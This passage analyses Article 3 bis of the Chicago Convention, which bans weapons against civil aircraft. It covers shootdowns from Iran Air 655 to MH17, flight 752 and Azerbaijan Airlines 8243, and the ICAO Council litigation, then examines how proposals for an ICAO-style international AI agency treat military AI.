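Under paragraph (a), no state may use weapons against a civil aircraft "in flight", a phrase that excludes aircraft parked on the ground. Because the prohibition covers only weapons, fighters may still intercept an airliner, signal to it and escort it, but they must not endanger the aircraft or the lives of the people on board. A fighter pilot who forced an airliner into a mountainside without firing a shot would break that duty.

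Paragraph (a) of Article 3 bis ends by stating that it does not modify the rights and obligations of states under the United Nations Charter. According to Huang, commentators thought this reservation was unnecessary because the right of self-defence exists whether or not a treaty mentions it. They also argued that an aircraft carrying out an armed attack may no longer be civil, in which case the article would not protect it. This second argument makes the protection depend again on how a government classifies the aircraft, which became a practical problem after hijackers used airliners as weapons in September 2001.

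Under paragraph (b), a government may order a civil aircraft to land at a designated airport if the aircraft has entered the country's airspace without permission, or if the government has good reason to believe that its use conflicts with the Convention's aims. The government may also give the aircraft other instructions to end the violation. It may enforce these orders by any appropriate means consistent with international law, including paragraph (a). Each member also agrees to publish its interception regulations.

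Paragraph (c) obliges civil aircraft to comply with such orders. The state where an aircraft is registered, or where its operator is based, must make compliance compulsory, set severe penalties for disobedience and refer violations to its authorities. States do not normally have to make sure their citizens obey another country's laws abroad. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention was already an exception, since it requires each state to ensure that its aircraft follow the rules of the air wherever they fly.

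If a Thai airliner enters a neighbouring country's airspace without permission and its captain ignores an order to land, the neighbour's fighters may fly alongside, signal and follow it to the border. They may not shoot at it, so the neighbour has no means of stopping it by force in the air. The neighbour can then ask Thailand to act against the captain under Thai law and, if Thailand does nothing, protest or bring a complaint to ICAO's Council. The drafters accepted that some offending aircraft would escape, presumably because they thought this was better than killing innocent passengers.

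Paragraph (d) requires each member to take measures to prohibit the deliberate use of its civil aircraft for purposes inconsistent with the Convention's aims. It goes further than Article 4, in which governments promise not to misuse civil aviation themselves, because it also covers private operators. But "inconsistent with the aims" is as vague here as in Article 4, and a government could read it to cover espionage, smuggling or much else.

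The drafters stated that paragraph (d) does not affect paragraph (a). Therefore, if an airliner enters a country's airspace to spy, that country's government cannot justify firing on it by claiming that the country responsible for the airliner failed to prevent the misuse.

### What the article leaves in place

Article 3 bis regulates what a state's armed forces may do to civil aircraft. It does not bring fighters, their pilots or their missiles under ICAO's standards, and Article 3(a) still excludes state aircraft.

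Like Article 3(c) and (d), Article 3 bis places duties on the governments that fly state aircraft. But the due regard clause lets governments write their own rules, whereas Article 3 bis prohibits a particular act. Outsiders can tell whether a government has fired on an airliner much more easily than whether its regulations took enough account of airliners. A prohibition like this is probably the easiest kind of military rule to add to a civil treaty, because no one has to inspect military equipment to check compliance.

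Article 3 bis also does not tell armed forces how to establish that an aircraft is civil. Not doing so was the main failure over Sakhalin, and ICAO addressed it mostly through its annexes. According to ICAO, the Council amended four of them after the 1983 investigation, including those on the rules of the air and air traffic services, and the changes applied from November 1986. ICAO also published a manual on interceptions in 1984. The American objection in 1985 that the Council had no authority over military interceptors arose during this work.

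Because the delegates put the rule in the Chicago Convention rather than in a separate treaty, it is also subject to Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in war or a declared national emergency. A government could therefore argue that it may disregard Article 3 bis during fighting, when the danger to airliners is greatest. Huang doubts that this argument would work for paragraph (a). In his view, the paragraph reflects customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, so the duty would remain even if the treaty were suspended. By 2009 no government had invoked Article 89 to justify shooting down a civil aircraft. Huang still thinks the drafters should have added the words "notwithstanding Article 89".

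### A new rule or an old one

Lawyers have disagreed about whether paragraph (a) created a rule or recorded an existing customary one. A treaty amendment binds only the states that ratify it, but a customary rule would also have bound the Soviet Union in 1983 and would bind states that never ratify Article 3 bis.

Several lawyers involved in the drafting thought the rule predated Article 3 bis. Gilbert Guillaume, later president of the International Court of Justice, wrote that paragraph (a) was "not a new rule of law", and Milde agreed that the principle existed independently of the text. They could point to the article's use of "recognize" and "every State", and to the Corfu Channel judgment, which based the duty to warn ships partly on "elementary considerations of humanity". None of the governments that had shot down airliners had claimed an unlimited right to do so without warning.

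ICAO's Council later took the same position, describing Article 3 bis in its *Resolution Adopted by the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1993) as reaffirming a fundamental principle of general international law. This is some evidence of what governments believed by 1993, but weaker evidence of the law in 1983, because they had already voted for the amendment.

Huang summarises a study of earlier state practice by John Augustin, another ICAO lawyer, who reached a different conclusion. Augustin thought that customary law before 1984 allowed a government to use weapons against a civil aircraft as a last resort, if an important security interest was at stake, the aircraft had ignored appropriate instructions and warnings, and the force was proportionate. Under Article 3 bis, only self-defence against an armed attack can justify using weapons. He gives the example of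 a pilot who privately photographs military installations to sell the pictures. The photographs might threaten national security, but they are not an armed attack, so Article 3 bis forbids using weapons against the aircraft, which the older law might have allowed.

Augustin's view fits the earlier evidence better. The national laws that ICAO's staff collected in 1956 are hard to reconcile with a complete ban, and some governments had denied outright that one existed. The older law probably forbade firing on a civil aircraft without proper warning, while the broader prohibition was new. Huang's position is close to this, since he thinks treaties that restate customary law usually also develop it.

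The disagreement makes little difference to KAL 007. Even under Augustin's version of the older law, the Soviet forces had to give appropriate warnings, and the airliner's crew noticed none. The Soviet Union's better defence was that it had not known the aircraft was civil, but that defence depends on whether it had tried hard enough to find out.

### Fourteen years to enter into force

Article 3 bis entered into force on 1 October 1998. Under Article 94 of the Chicago Convention, an amendment needs ratification by at least two-thirds of the member states, and the Assembly had set the required number for Article 3 bis at 102. Even then, an amendment applies only to the states that have ratified it.

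Huang estimates that amendments to the Convention take about fifteen years or longer to enter into force, so the delay does not show that governments had second thoughts about the rule. The 1980 amendment on leased aircraft, which is much less controversial, took seventeen years. Each government has to take the text through its own legal procedure, and there is no deadline. Many may have seen little urgency in ratifying a rule they believed already bound them. ICAO's Council appealed to governments again to ratify it in 1993, when it closed the KAL 007 investigation.

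ICAO's interception standards took effect twelve years before Article 3 bis, because members accept a standard by not objecting to it but must ratify an amendment. By July 2008, nearly 25 years after the Assembly unanimously adopted Article 3 bis, 138 of ICAO's 190 members had ratified it. Governments founding an AI agency therefore could not safely leave military AI out of the treaty and count on adding a rule after the first disaster. Unless they chose an easier amendment procedure, the rule could take a decade or more to bind anyone, and some governments would never accept it.

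## 1985 to 2026: how Article 3 bis has worked in later shootdowns

American and Cuban forces each shot down civil aircraft after ICAO's Assembly adopted Article 3 bis in 1984 but before it entered into force in 1998. The amendment did not yet bind either government, so the arguments depended on customary law and on what ICAO's Council was willing to say.

### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq war, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Iran Air Airbus A300 that had just left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The *Vincennes* had been exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards the ship. The Airbus was climbing along a civil airway, and its transponder was sending a civil code.

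The Americans called the aircraft several times on distress frequencies and got no answer. ICAO's Council ordered a fact-finding investigation, as it had after KAL 007. The investigators reported that American warships in the Gulf could not listen to any civil air traffic control frequency except the distress frequency. With the right radio, the warship's crew could have heard the airliner's pilots talking normally to controllers. In March 1989 the Council deplored the loss of the aircraft and attributed it to errors in identification, but did not condemn the United States.

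Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that May. It presented the case partly as an appeal against the Council's decision and alleged a breach of Article 3 bis, among other rules. The United States objected that the Court had no jurisdiction. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the Court ruled on that objection. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to end this and other disputes, including $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. The Court therefore never decided whether a government breaches Article 3 bis if it fires on an airliner by mistake.

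### Two Cessnas, 1996

On 24 February 1996, a Cuban MiG-29 destroyed two small Cessnas north of Havana and killed the four men on board. The planes belonged to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group in Miami that searched for refugees on rafts and also dropped leaflets over Havana. A third plane briefly entered Cuban airspace and escaped. Cuba argued that it was defending its sovereignty after repeated violations. ICAO's investigators concluded that both Cessnas had been over the high seas and that the Cuban authorities had not tried other means first, such as calling them by radio.

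The Cuban pilots knew they were firing at light civil aircraft. In July 1996 the United Nations Security Council voted 13 to none, with Russia and China abstaining, to condemn such attacks as contrary to customary rules "codified" in Article 3 bis. It thus applied the rule to Cuba before the amendment was in force.

The resolution imposed no penalty. The families of three of the men sued Cuba in Miami, where a judge awarded them about $187 million in 1997. They eventually collected roughly half of it from Cuban assets that the American government had frozen, which was possible only because the assets were in the United States.

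### Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, 2014

On 17 July 2014 a Buk, a radar-guided surface-to-air missile, destroyed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 at 33,000 feet over eastern Ukraine, where the Ukrainian army was fighting separatists backed by Russia. The plane was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur. All 298 people on board died, including 80 children, according to Government.nl's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026), issued by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. Of the dead, 196 were Dutch citizens and 38 had lived in Australia.

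A joint criminal investigation by the five governments traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade from Kursk. In November 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three men, two of them Russians, to life imprisonment in their absence and acquitted a fourth. The court thought they had probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft.

Russia denies any part in the shooting. TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* sets out the Russian foreign ministry's claims that Ukrainian forces fired the missile and that Ukraine should have closed its airspace completely. The second claim has some merit. Ukraine had closed its airspace in the area only below 32,000 feet, and the Dutch Safety Board, which led the technical investigation, concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close all of the airspace there. But that failure does not excuse whoever fired the missile.

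In July 2015, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have created an international tribunal for the downing of Flight MH17. As in 1983, states could still turn to ICAO's Council, where no state has a veto.

### How the Council took jurisdiction

The Netherlands and Australia brought their claim on 14 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They asked the Council to find that Russia had broken Article 3 bis by unlawfully using a weapon against MH17, and to order compensation and other remedies. Russia objected to the Council's jurisdiction, but the Council rejected the objection in March 2023 (Skift 2023).

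The ICAO Council can judge an act of war even though the Chicago Convention excludes state aircraft. Article 84 covers any disagreement about the Convention and makes no exception for military conduct. Article 3 bis binds governments, although Article 3(a) exempts their military aircraft from the technical rules, and a missile launcher on the ground is not an aircraft anyway. If the Council could not hear claims about armed forces, nobody could use Article 84 to enforce the ban on firing at airliners.

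Russia could also argue that the real dispute was about the war. The Council had rejected a similar argument from Qatar's neighbours in 2018, by 23 votes to 4 with 6 abstentions (ICJ, *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020*, 2020). The ICJ upheld that decision, holding that the Council does not lose jurisdiction over a disagreement about the treaty merely because it arose in a broader context (ICJ, 2020). By the same reasoning, the Council could decide whether Russia had broken Article 3 bis without deciding who was in the right in eastern Ukraine.

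Russia withdrew from the proceedings on 17 June 2024. The Council held its hearings on the merits without Russia, in June and October 2024 and February 2025. The Council therefore reached its view of the facts after hearing oral argument only from the other side.

### The finding of 2025

The Council voted in secret on 12 May 2025. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), a letter from the Dutch foreign minister to parliament, gives the result as 22 votes for the claim and 3 against, with 10 abstentions. Australia was on the Council but could not vote because it was a party to the dispute. The claim needed a majority of all 36 members, or 19 votes, so it received three more than it needed. ICAO announced that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between states.

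The written decision followed on 30 June. The Council found that a state does not violate Article 3 bis if it uses force in accordance with the United Nations Charter, or if its operations in an armed conflict comply with international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war. *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* (Pezzano, 2026) quotes the central paragraph. The Council took Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in war, to support this view.

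The Council thus accepted that a war can change what Article 3 bis requires, but not that it makes the article irrelevant. Under humanitarian law, an attacker must do everything feasible to check that a target is military. An aviation council applying this test has to judge how a missile crew behaved, which is far from its usual work on airworthiness and air traffic.

Russia reads Article 89 much more broadly. It calls the article a "military exclusion clause" and argues in its application to the ICJ that the Convention "does not apply to situations of armed conflict" (The Moscow Times, 2025). If Russia is right, the Council should have dismissed the case, because the Council can settle only disputes about the Convention.

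The broad wording of Article 89 supports Russia's argument, but the argument has at least two difficulties. The article applies "in case of war", which Pezzano takes to mean armed conflict between states, and Russia denied in 2014 that it was a party to the fighting in Ukraine. Pezzano also argues that an aggressor cannot benefit from the article, citing draft rules by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under these rules, a state that commits aggression may not suspend a treaty to its own advantage because of the war it started. He concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17, since no authoritative body had found that Russia committed aggression in that part of Ukraine in 2014.

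Huang's view is that the ban is also customary law, and so survives even if Article 89 suspends the treaty. In that case, the Netherlands and Australia would have to find another court, because the Council has no general power to rule on customary law.

### Remedies and the appeal

On 21 May 2025 the Council decided unanimously that the parties must start negotiating in good faith on the legal consequences and report back regularly. It did not award compensation. The Netherlands and Australia asked Russia to begin negotiations.

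Russia instead appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, five days before the deadline. According to AP (2025), the appeal challenges the decision "on all grounds", including jurisdiction, applicable law, factual findings and procedure. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the Court rules, so Russia has no enforceable duty to negotiate in the meantime.

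Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to TASS. The Netherlands and Australia must answer it before any oral hearings, and РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026) reported that a Russian foreign ministry lawyer expected this stage to be long. ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Russian government was still promising to use the case to expose bias among the investigators and courts that had blamed Russia. As of December 2026, the Court had not ruled and the Council's finding had led to no compensation.

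The outcome of Russia's appeal is hard to predict because the ICJ has never reviewed a Council finding on the merits, so it is unclear how closely it would re-examine the facts. Foysal counts five ICJ proceedings over Council decisions in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*. The Court has decided three of them, all concerning the Council's jurisdiction. Russia's complaint that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges has some force, but it is less persuasive from a government that stayed away from the hearings.

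The European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for destroying MH17. In its judgment of 9 July 2025, it found that Russia had violated the right to life of those on board, both by deploying the Buk launcher and by failing to take appropriate measures to prevent the deaths. It also found that Russia had not investigated properly, and that its continued denials had contributed to suffering among the relatives severe enough to count as inhuman treatment. The judgment is final, but the court postponed its decision on compensation, partly to await the outcome of the ICAO case, and Russia had already left the European human rights system in 2022.

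The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, has been tallying what the disaster has cost the state, for a claim that the Dutch government intends to bring to ICAO. The tally leaves out the relatives' own losses.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 Iranian forces fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. Most were Iranian nationals, and many lived in Canada. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. It first denied shooting the aircraft down, then admitted it three days later. In its application to the ICJ, *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), Iran says that the missile unit mistook the airliner for a hostile target and fired without the authorisation that military regulations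 required.

Because the aircraft crashed in Iran, ICAO's accident investigation rules put Iran in charge of the inquiry, and its investigators confirmed the military's explanation. A government that shoots down an airliner over its own territory can therefore be responsible for investigating itself. Canada, which had lost more of its citizens and residents than any country but Iran, had only a limited role.

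Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the ICJ in 2023 under the treaty on sabotage of civil aircraft. They also brought a claim before ICAO's Council on 8 January 2024, the fourth anniversary of the shootdown, alleging a breach of Article 3 bis. Iran accepts that its forces fired the missiles but denies that it broke the Chicago Convention. Its defence may therefore raise the question left open by its 1996 settlement with the United States.

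The Council has not reached that question. Iran first objected that the four governments had never genuinely negotiated, because they wanted it to admit a breach beforehand, and that the United Kingdom had not proved any British nationals were on board. On 17 March 2025, the Council rejected both objections in a single vote of 21 to 4, with 8 abstentions. Brazil's representative dissented on the first objection, arguing that a demand to admit responsibility did not seem compatible with genuine negotiation.

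According to Iran's application, each party had thirty minutes to speak and five for rebuttal, and the Council members then voted immediately, without asking a question or deliberating. It also says that the text they adopted allowed the United Kingdom to sue as a state concerned in the disagreement, while the version Iran received in April gave a narrower ground, that the United Kingdom was "specially affected". The difference matters beyond this case because governments with no victims might be able to enforce Article 3 bis under the first version but not the second.

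This is Iran's account, written to have the decision overturned, though Iran attached both texts. If it is accurate, the Council treated a complicated legal question much like a routine agenda item. Iran appealed to the ICJ on 17 April 2025, and the Court has since given the parties more time for their second round of written arguments, according to the ICJ's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84*.

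### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, 2024

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones. Something exploded near the aircraft and damaged its controls. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, and it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

Three days later President Vladimir Putin apologised to his Azerbaijani counterpart, Ilham Aliyev, because the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not say that Russian forces had caused it. Aliyev demanded that Russia admit fault, punish those responsible and pay compensation. In July 2025 he said his government was preparing an international case. In October 2025 Putin told Aliyev that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft, and promised compensation.

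ICAO had a smaller part here than in the MH17 case. Its rules gave the accident investigation to Kazakhstan, where the aircraft had come down, and Brazil took part because Embraer is Brazilian. The admission came through talks between the two presidents. Russia needed Azerbaijan's cooperation on trade and transport, which gave Azerbaijan more influence over Russia than the MH17 families had. The threat of a lawsuit may also have helped.

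### Who has ratified

Article 3 bis had 138 parties in 2008 and probably has more than 150 now, out of ICAO's 193 members. The parties include Russia, China, Britain, France and Iran.

The United States, which has the most military aircraft in the world, is the most prominent of the major military powers that have not ratified Article 3 bis. It voted for the article in 1984 and relied on the same principle against Cuba in 1996. But if an American missile destroyed another country's airliner, that country could not base a claim at ICAO on Article 3 bis, because the United States has not ratified it. The country would have to find a breach of some other article or argue customary law elsewhere.

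### Has the rule prevented shootings?

Article 3 bis has given victims' governments a place to bring a claim and a standard to base it on. After the shootdowns of a Libyan airliner in 1973 and KAL 007 in 1983, they could get little more from ICAO than an investigation and a political condemnation. In the MH17 case, the Council heard written and oral argument and found a breach, almost eleven years after the shootdown. No family has yet received money because of a Council ruling. The money that governments and families have obtained has come from settlements or national courts.

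It is much harder to tell whether the rule has deterred anyone. The five shootings described here, which killed 806 people, are too few over almost four decades to reveal a trend. Suppose that six shootings would have been expected over such a period without the rule, and that they happened independently of one another. Chance alone would then produce three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time, so even half the expected number would be weak evidence that the rule worked. The best evidence would be cases in which a commander held fire because the aircraft was civil, but armed forces rarely publish those.

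After Article 3 bis was adopted, several Latin American countries claimed a right to fire on civil aircraft and authorised their air forces to shoot down suspected drug planes. In April 2001 a Peruvian fighter, directed to its target with help from an American surveillance aircraft, fired on a small plane carrying missionaries and killed a woman and her baby daughter. Peru's air force knew the plane was civil but fired because it suspected smuggling, and Article 3 bis forbids shooting for that reason.

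### Most of the shootings were mistakes

Critics of the ban can reply that it addresses the wrong problem. In four of the five cases, the people firing seem to have mistaken the airliner for something else or been firing at something else nearby. As with KAL 007, a ban does not deter someone who believes the target is military. The missile unit at Tehran broke its own side's rules by firing without permission, so another rule would hardly have helped.

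This is largely right about the moment of firing, but governments decide much earlier how to train missile crews, what radios to give them and when to let them fire without permission. If a state is responsible for mistakes as well as deliberate attacks, it has some reason to spend money on identifying aircraft. The finding against Russia suggests that states are responsible for mistakes, since the crew probably thought they were shooting at a military aircraft. But the incentive is weak when a ruling comes a decade later and the losing government can appeal.

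A ban on particular military uses in an AI agency's treaty would have the same limit. It could restrain a government from knowingly breaking it, but would do little about a targeting system that mistook civilians for soldiers unless the treaty also required checks on how the system identified its targets.

Keeping airliners away from the fighting would probably have saved more lives than a stricter ban on shooting them down. MH17 was flying a thousand feet above the closed airspace, and flight 752 took off from an airport that Iran had left open while its air defences waited for an American attack. After MH17, ICAO published guidance on assessing the risk of flying over conflict zones. But Article 9 of the Chicago Convention allows a government to close dangerous airspace without requiring it to. A government at war may be reluctant to close its airspace, because it would lose overflight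 fees and would be admitting that it could not keep airliners safe.

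## 2023 to 2026: proposals for an ICAO-style AI agency and what they do with military AI

The fullest plan for an ICAO-style AI agency is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and check whether governments enforce them. The agency would deal only with civilian AI. Trager and his co-authors explained this limit, whereas the negotiators at Chicago left no record of why they excluded state aircraft.

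### Certifying governments instead of companies

The agency would certify jurisdictions and leave individual companies and AI systems to national regulators. A government seeking a certificate would write the international standards into its own law, license its AI companies and punish violations. The agency would examine whether the law met the standards and whether the regulator could enforce it. Trager and colleagues modelled this arrangement on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization, which audits how governments oversee shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards.

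ICAO's audits give each government a score, and other governments decide whether a low score should have consequences. By issuing certificates, the AI agency would itself decide which countries passed, so governments would probably fight harder over who sat on its board. One option is to reserve seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, does this for the leaders in nuclear technology.

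Certifying governments rather than companies also limits what the agency learns about companies' secrets. An international inspector inside a leading AI company could pass its training methods to a rival state, whereas a national regulator would keep them within the country. But the agency would still need some of this knowledge to write good standards. If a company found a way to train its models with a tenth of the computation, a standard that applies above a fixed amount of computation would miss models as capable as those it used to cover. The agency could correct the standard only if somebody disclosed the improvement. Trager and colleagues suggest private briefings for a few trusted staff, which is how the IAEA handles intelligence reports, but concede that this would not fully solve the problem.

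Their plan could work with many different standards. As an example, they sketch three licences that every certified government would require:

- Developers would need a licence for each model trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10^24 arithmetic operations.
- Companies that train models above a certain scale would need a licence that depended on their security and their record of compliance.
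- Data centres with more than, for instance, 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too. Their operators would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed companies and projects, and report customers who were training frontier models.

The example figures are reasonably consistent, since a data centre at the lower limit of 1,000 chips could train a model at the lower limit of 10^24 operations in about 29 days. This assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, which gives 4 × 10^17 operations a second in total.

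Countries too small to run a capable regulator could ask the agency to monitor their companies directly.

### Trade as the means of enforcement

Like ICAO, the agency would have no power to punish anyone. Certified states would instead refuse to import products made even partly with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. If a Brazilian manufacturer used a model trained in an uncertified country to design a car's brakes, certified countries would refuse to import the car, even if Brazil itself were certified. This would be hard to enforce, because inspectors couldn't tell from a finished car which model its engineers had used.

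Certified states could also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other AI technology to uncertified states. These export controls look more practical, since chips are physical objects and few companies make the best ones.

A stronger version would make both bans a condition of certification, so that every member had to write them into its own law. Governments usually need political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each hopes that another will do it. Under this version, the penalties would apply unless governments found the political will to waive them. But such an agreement would be harder to launch, and others might drop the condition if one or two large markets left.

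The Chicago Convention does not use trade in this way. Governments left routes and fares to bilateral deals, and nobody needs ICAO's approval to buy an airliner. An AI agency that followed the Convention more closely would leave export controls and access to computing power to separate negotiations. Trager and colleagues also expect that a certificate would be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because governments restrict chip exports for geopolitical reasons as well. Countries would have less reason to join if they could meet every standard and still get no chips.

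As evidence that such bodies work, they point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. That is weak evidence for ICAO's influence, because the comparison starts in a war year, before ICAO existed, and doesn't account for better technology. The more relevant precedent is probably governments shutting other countries' airlines out of their markets, as described earlier.

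### Two ways of defining civilian AI

Trager and colleagues count AI as civilian unless it was "built under the direct authority of the state" for a sensitive purpose, and give military and intelligence work as examples. This is a developer test, because a system's status depends on who builds it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, also excludes systems "built by states for military or intelligence purposes", on the ground that they will need a distinct regulatory approach.

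The full report also contains a different definition, which distinguishes civilian from military AI by "the application context of the technology". This is a use test, like the one ICAO's staff recommended for aircraft.

When an air force plans its supply flights with a model built by a private company, the AI is civilian under the developer test and military under the use test. Trager and colleagues do not choose between the two definitions, although the choice decides whether the agency's standards would cover a large part of military AI.

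The developer test also leaves some doubt about which state projects it excludes. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention lists three services, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether that list is complete. The developer test gives military and intelligence services only as examples, so a government could plausibly add policing or border surveillance. It is clearer than Article 3 about intelligence services, because it names them. If a state commissioned a military model from a private contractor, the two might disagree about whether it was built under the state's direct authority, and the side each took would depend on which rules were stricter.

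### The reasons for starting with civilian AI

Trager and colleagues note that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that competition between them can be much more severe than competition between companies. The United States went ahead with the first nuclear test in 1945 even though scientists on the bomb project had thought there was a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. States that are behind in a technology may have the strongest incentive to neglect safety. The plan nevertheless makes civilian AI the first priority, for three reasons.

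Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas nuclear weapons and the internet began in state programmes. Companies produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models in 2022, when American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. In 2026, the best-known frontier models still come from private companies. This is a reason to regulate companies, but it does not show that an agency should leave alone armed forces, which are likely to want the best commercial models too.

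Civilian rules also looked achievable in 2023, when all the leading AI states were discussing domestic regulation and international bodies such as ICAO offered a template. This reason depends on politics and is weaker now.

The remaining reason is that arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian rules should not have to wait for it. Aviation history partly supports this. ICAO's standards spread within a few years of the Chicago Convention, while governments have never agreed on common safety rules for military aircraft. But they adopted Article 3 bis, a narrow prohibition on military force, within months after KAL 007 was shot down.

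Trager and colleagues hope that civilian regulation will eventually help govern military AI. Armed forces rely on civilian technology and supply chains, so better civilian products should make military systems safer. Civilian standards could also become what people expect of military AI, and regulators could test monitoring methods on companies first. The KC-46 tanker, whose airframe the FAA certified, is a good example of civilian rules improving military equipment. Aviation offers less support for the idea that an agency's authority will expand. After almost eighty years, ICAO still does not regulate state aircraft, and in 2015 the United States opposed any attempt to use it for that purpose.

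The military exclusion in this plan is therefore a matter of sequence. Trager and his co-authors call military regulation urgent and want governments to pursue it in parallel, perhaps under very different agreements. They set no date or condition for extending the agency's mandate.

### What the exclusion would mean for armed forces

Trager and colleagues refer to ICAO throughout but do not mention Article 3 of the Chicago Convention. Their plan includes nothing like the duties Article 3 places on governments, such as having due regard for civil aircraft. Under the plan, an armed force could write its own AI rules without considering civilians, and the agency would have no basis for objecting.

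The exclusion would also affect the trade rules. Suppose a certified country's defence ministry uses imported chips to train a model that selects targets. The ministry is acting under the state's authority, so the agency's standards do not apply and the country keeps its certificate. An uncertified country loses access to chips for its hospitals as well as its army. Certification would therefore help armed forces obtain chips without setting any conditions on their use. This might encourage governments to join, but the agency would do little to slow an arms race.

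The outcome is less clear if the ministry rented a commercial data centre. The operator's licence would require it to refuse unlicensed projects and report customers training frontier models, and the plan has no rule for military customers. Operators would need an exemption for these customers, or the agency's standards would apply to some military AI after all.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the agency might still track the location and ownership of AI chips, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material, and that this could help later efforts to regulate non-civilian AI. If governments agreed to include their military data centres, these records would at least give negotiators an idea of how much computing power each armed force could use.

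The proposals also leave open whether a treaty should establish the agency. It could instead be a private non-profit body, like the one that manages the internet's domain names, or a partnership between governments and companies. The founders of such a body could let its board vote to extend its mandate to military AI, avoiding a delay like the fourteen years Article 3 bis took to enter into force. But few governments would let a private organisation make rules for their armed forces.

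### Agencies that would regulate by capability

Some proposals have no military exclusion. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its models are ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force. It would focus on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, whoever builds or uses them. Trager also co-wrote this paper, so the difference may be more one of emphasis than of principle.

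Drawing the line by capability avoids having to decide which models are military. But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that models at the frontier a year earlier are already outdated and widely available, so the agency would have to keep moving the line or regulate systems that anyone can obtain.

The paper does not discuss Article 3 and deals with military AI only in passing. It describes arms control treaties on AI as a "more distant case", in which governments would fear that others were cheating in secret and that inspectors would expose their own secrets. Negotiations on verification were difficult for the chemical weapons treaty and failed for the biological weapons treaty. Verification may be somewhat easier for AI, because training an advanced model takes so much computing power that large projects are hard to hide.

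Another of the four institutions, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would develop AI or buy it from companies and share it with its members. Ho and colleagues suggest offering membership to countries that agree to restrict military AI development, and possibly excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes. Governments would get access to AI in return for accepting limits on their armed forces, an exchange ICAO has never been able to offer. Membership would mean little to the United States or China, whose companies already build the best models.

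Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a book of essays by outside experts with an opening chapter by the company, includes another scheme based partly on ICAO. A network of national AI safety institutes would write common standards. Developers would notify their home governments before training a highly capable model, and governments would share the information. Companies that rent out computing power would need a licence and would check that their customers had given notice.

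The scheme does not mention military developers. Under its terms, a provider would presumably notice a defence ministry that rented computing power, but might not notice one with its own data centre. Even for civilian AI, the scheme needs more agreement than exists. Microsoft notes that the American government had set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, while the European Union had chosen 10^25 for the models it considers a systemic risk.

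### The idea of an IAEA for AI

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Trager and colleagues understand an "IAEA for AI" as covering both military and civilian uses, and call it a desirable goal that will probably need prolonged effort. They also doubt that the IAEA's methods suit AI, because private companies and universities lead the field and referring violations to the United Nations Security Council is slow and highly political.

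The real IAEA has a narrower task than this reading implies. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, its inspectors verify declarations only from states without nuclear weapons. Julia Morse, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to Microsoft's book, describes their work as monitoring civilian nuclear programmes for diversion to weapons. The IAEA does not set safety standards for warheads. Its inspectors check that civilian programmes stay civilian, whereas ICAO leaves each government to classify its own aircraft as civilian or military.

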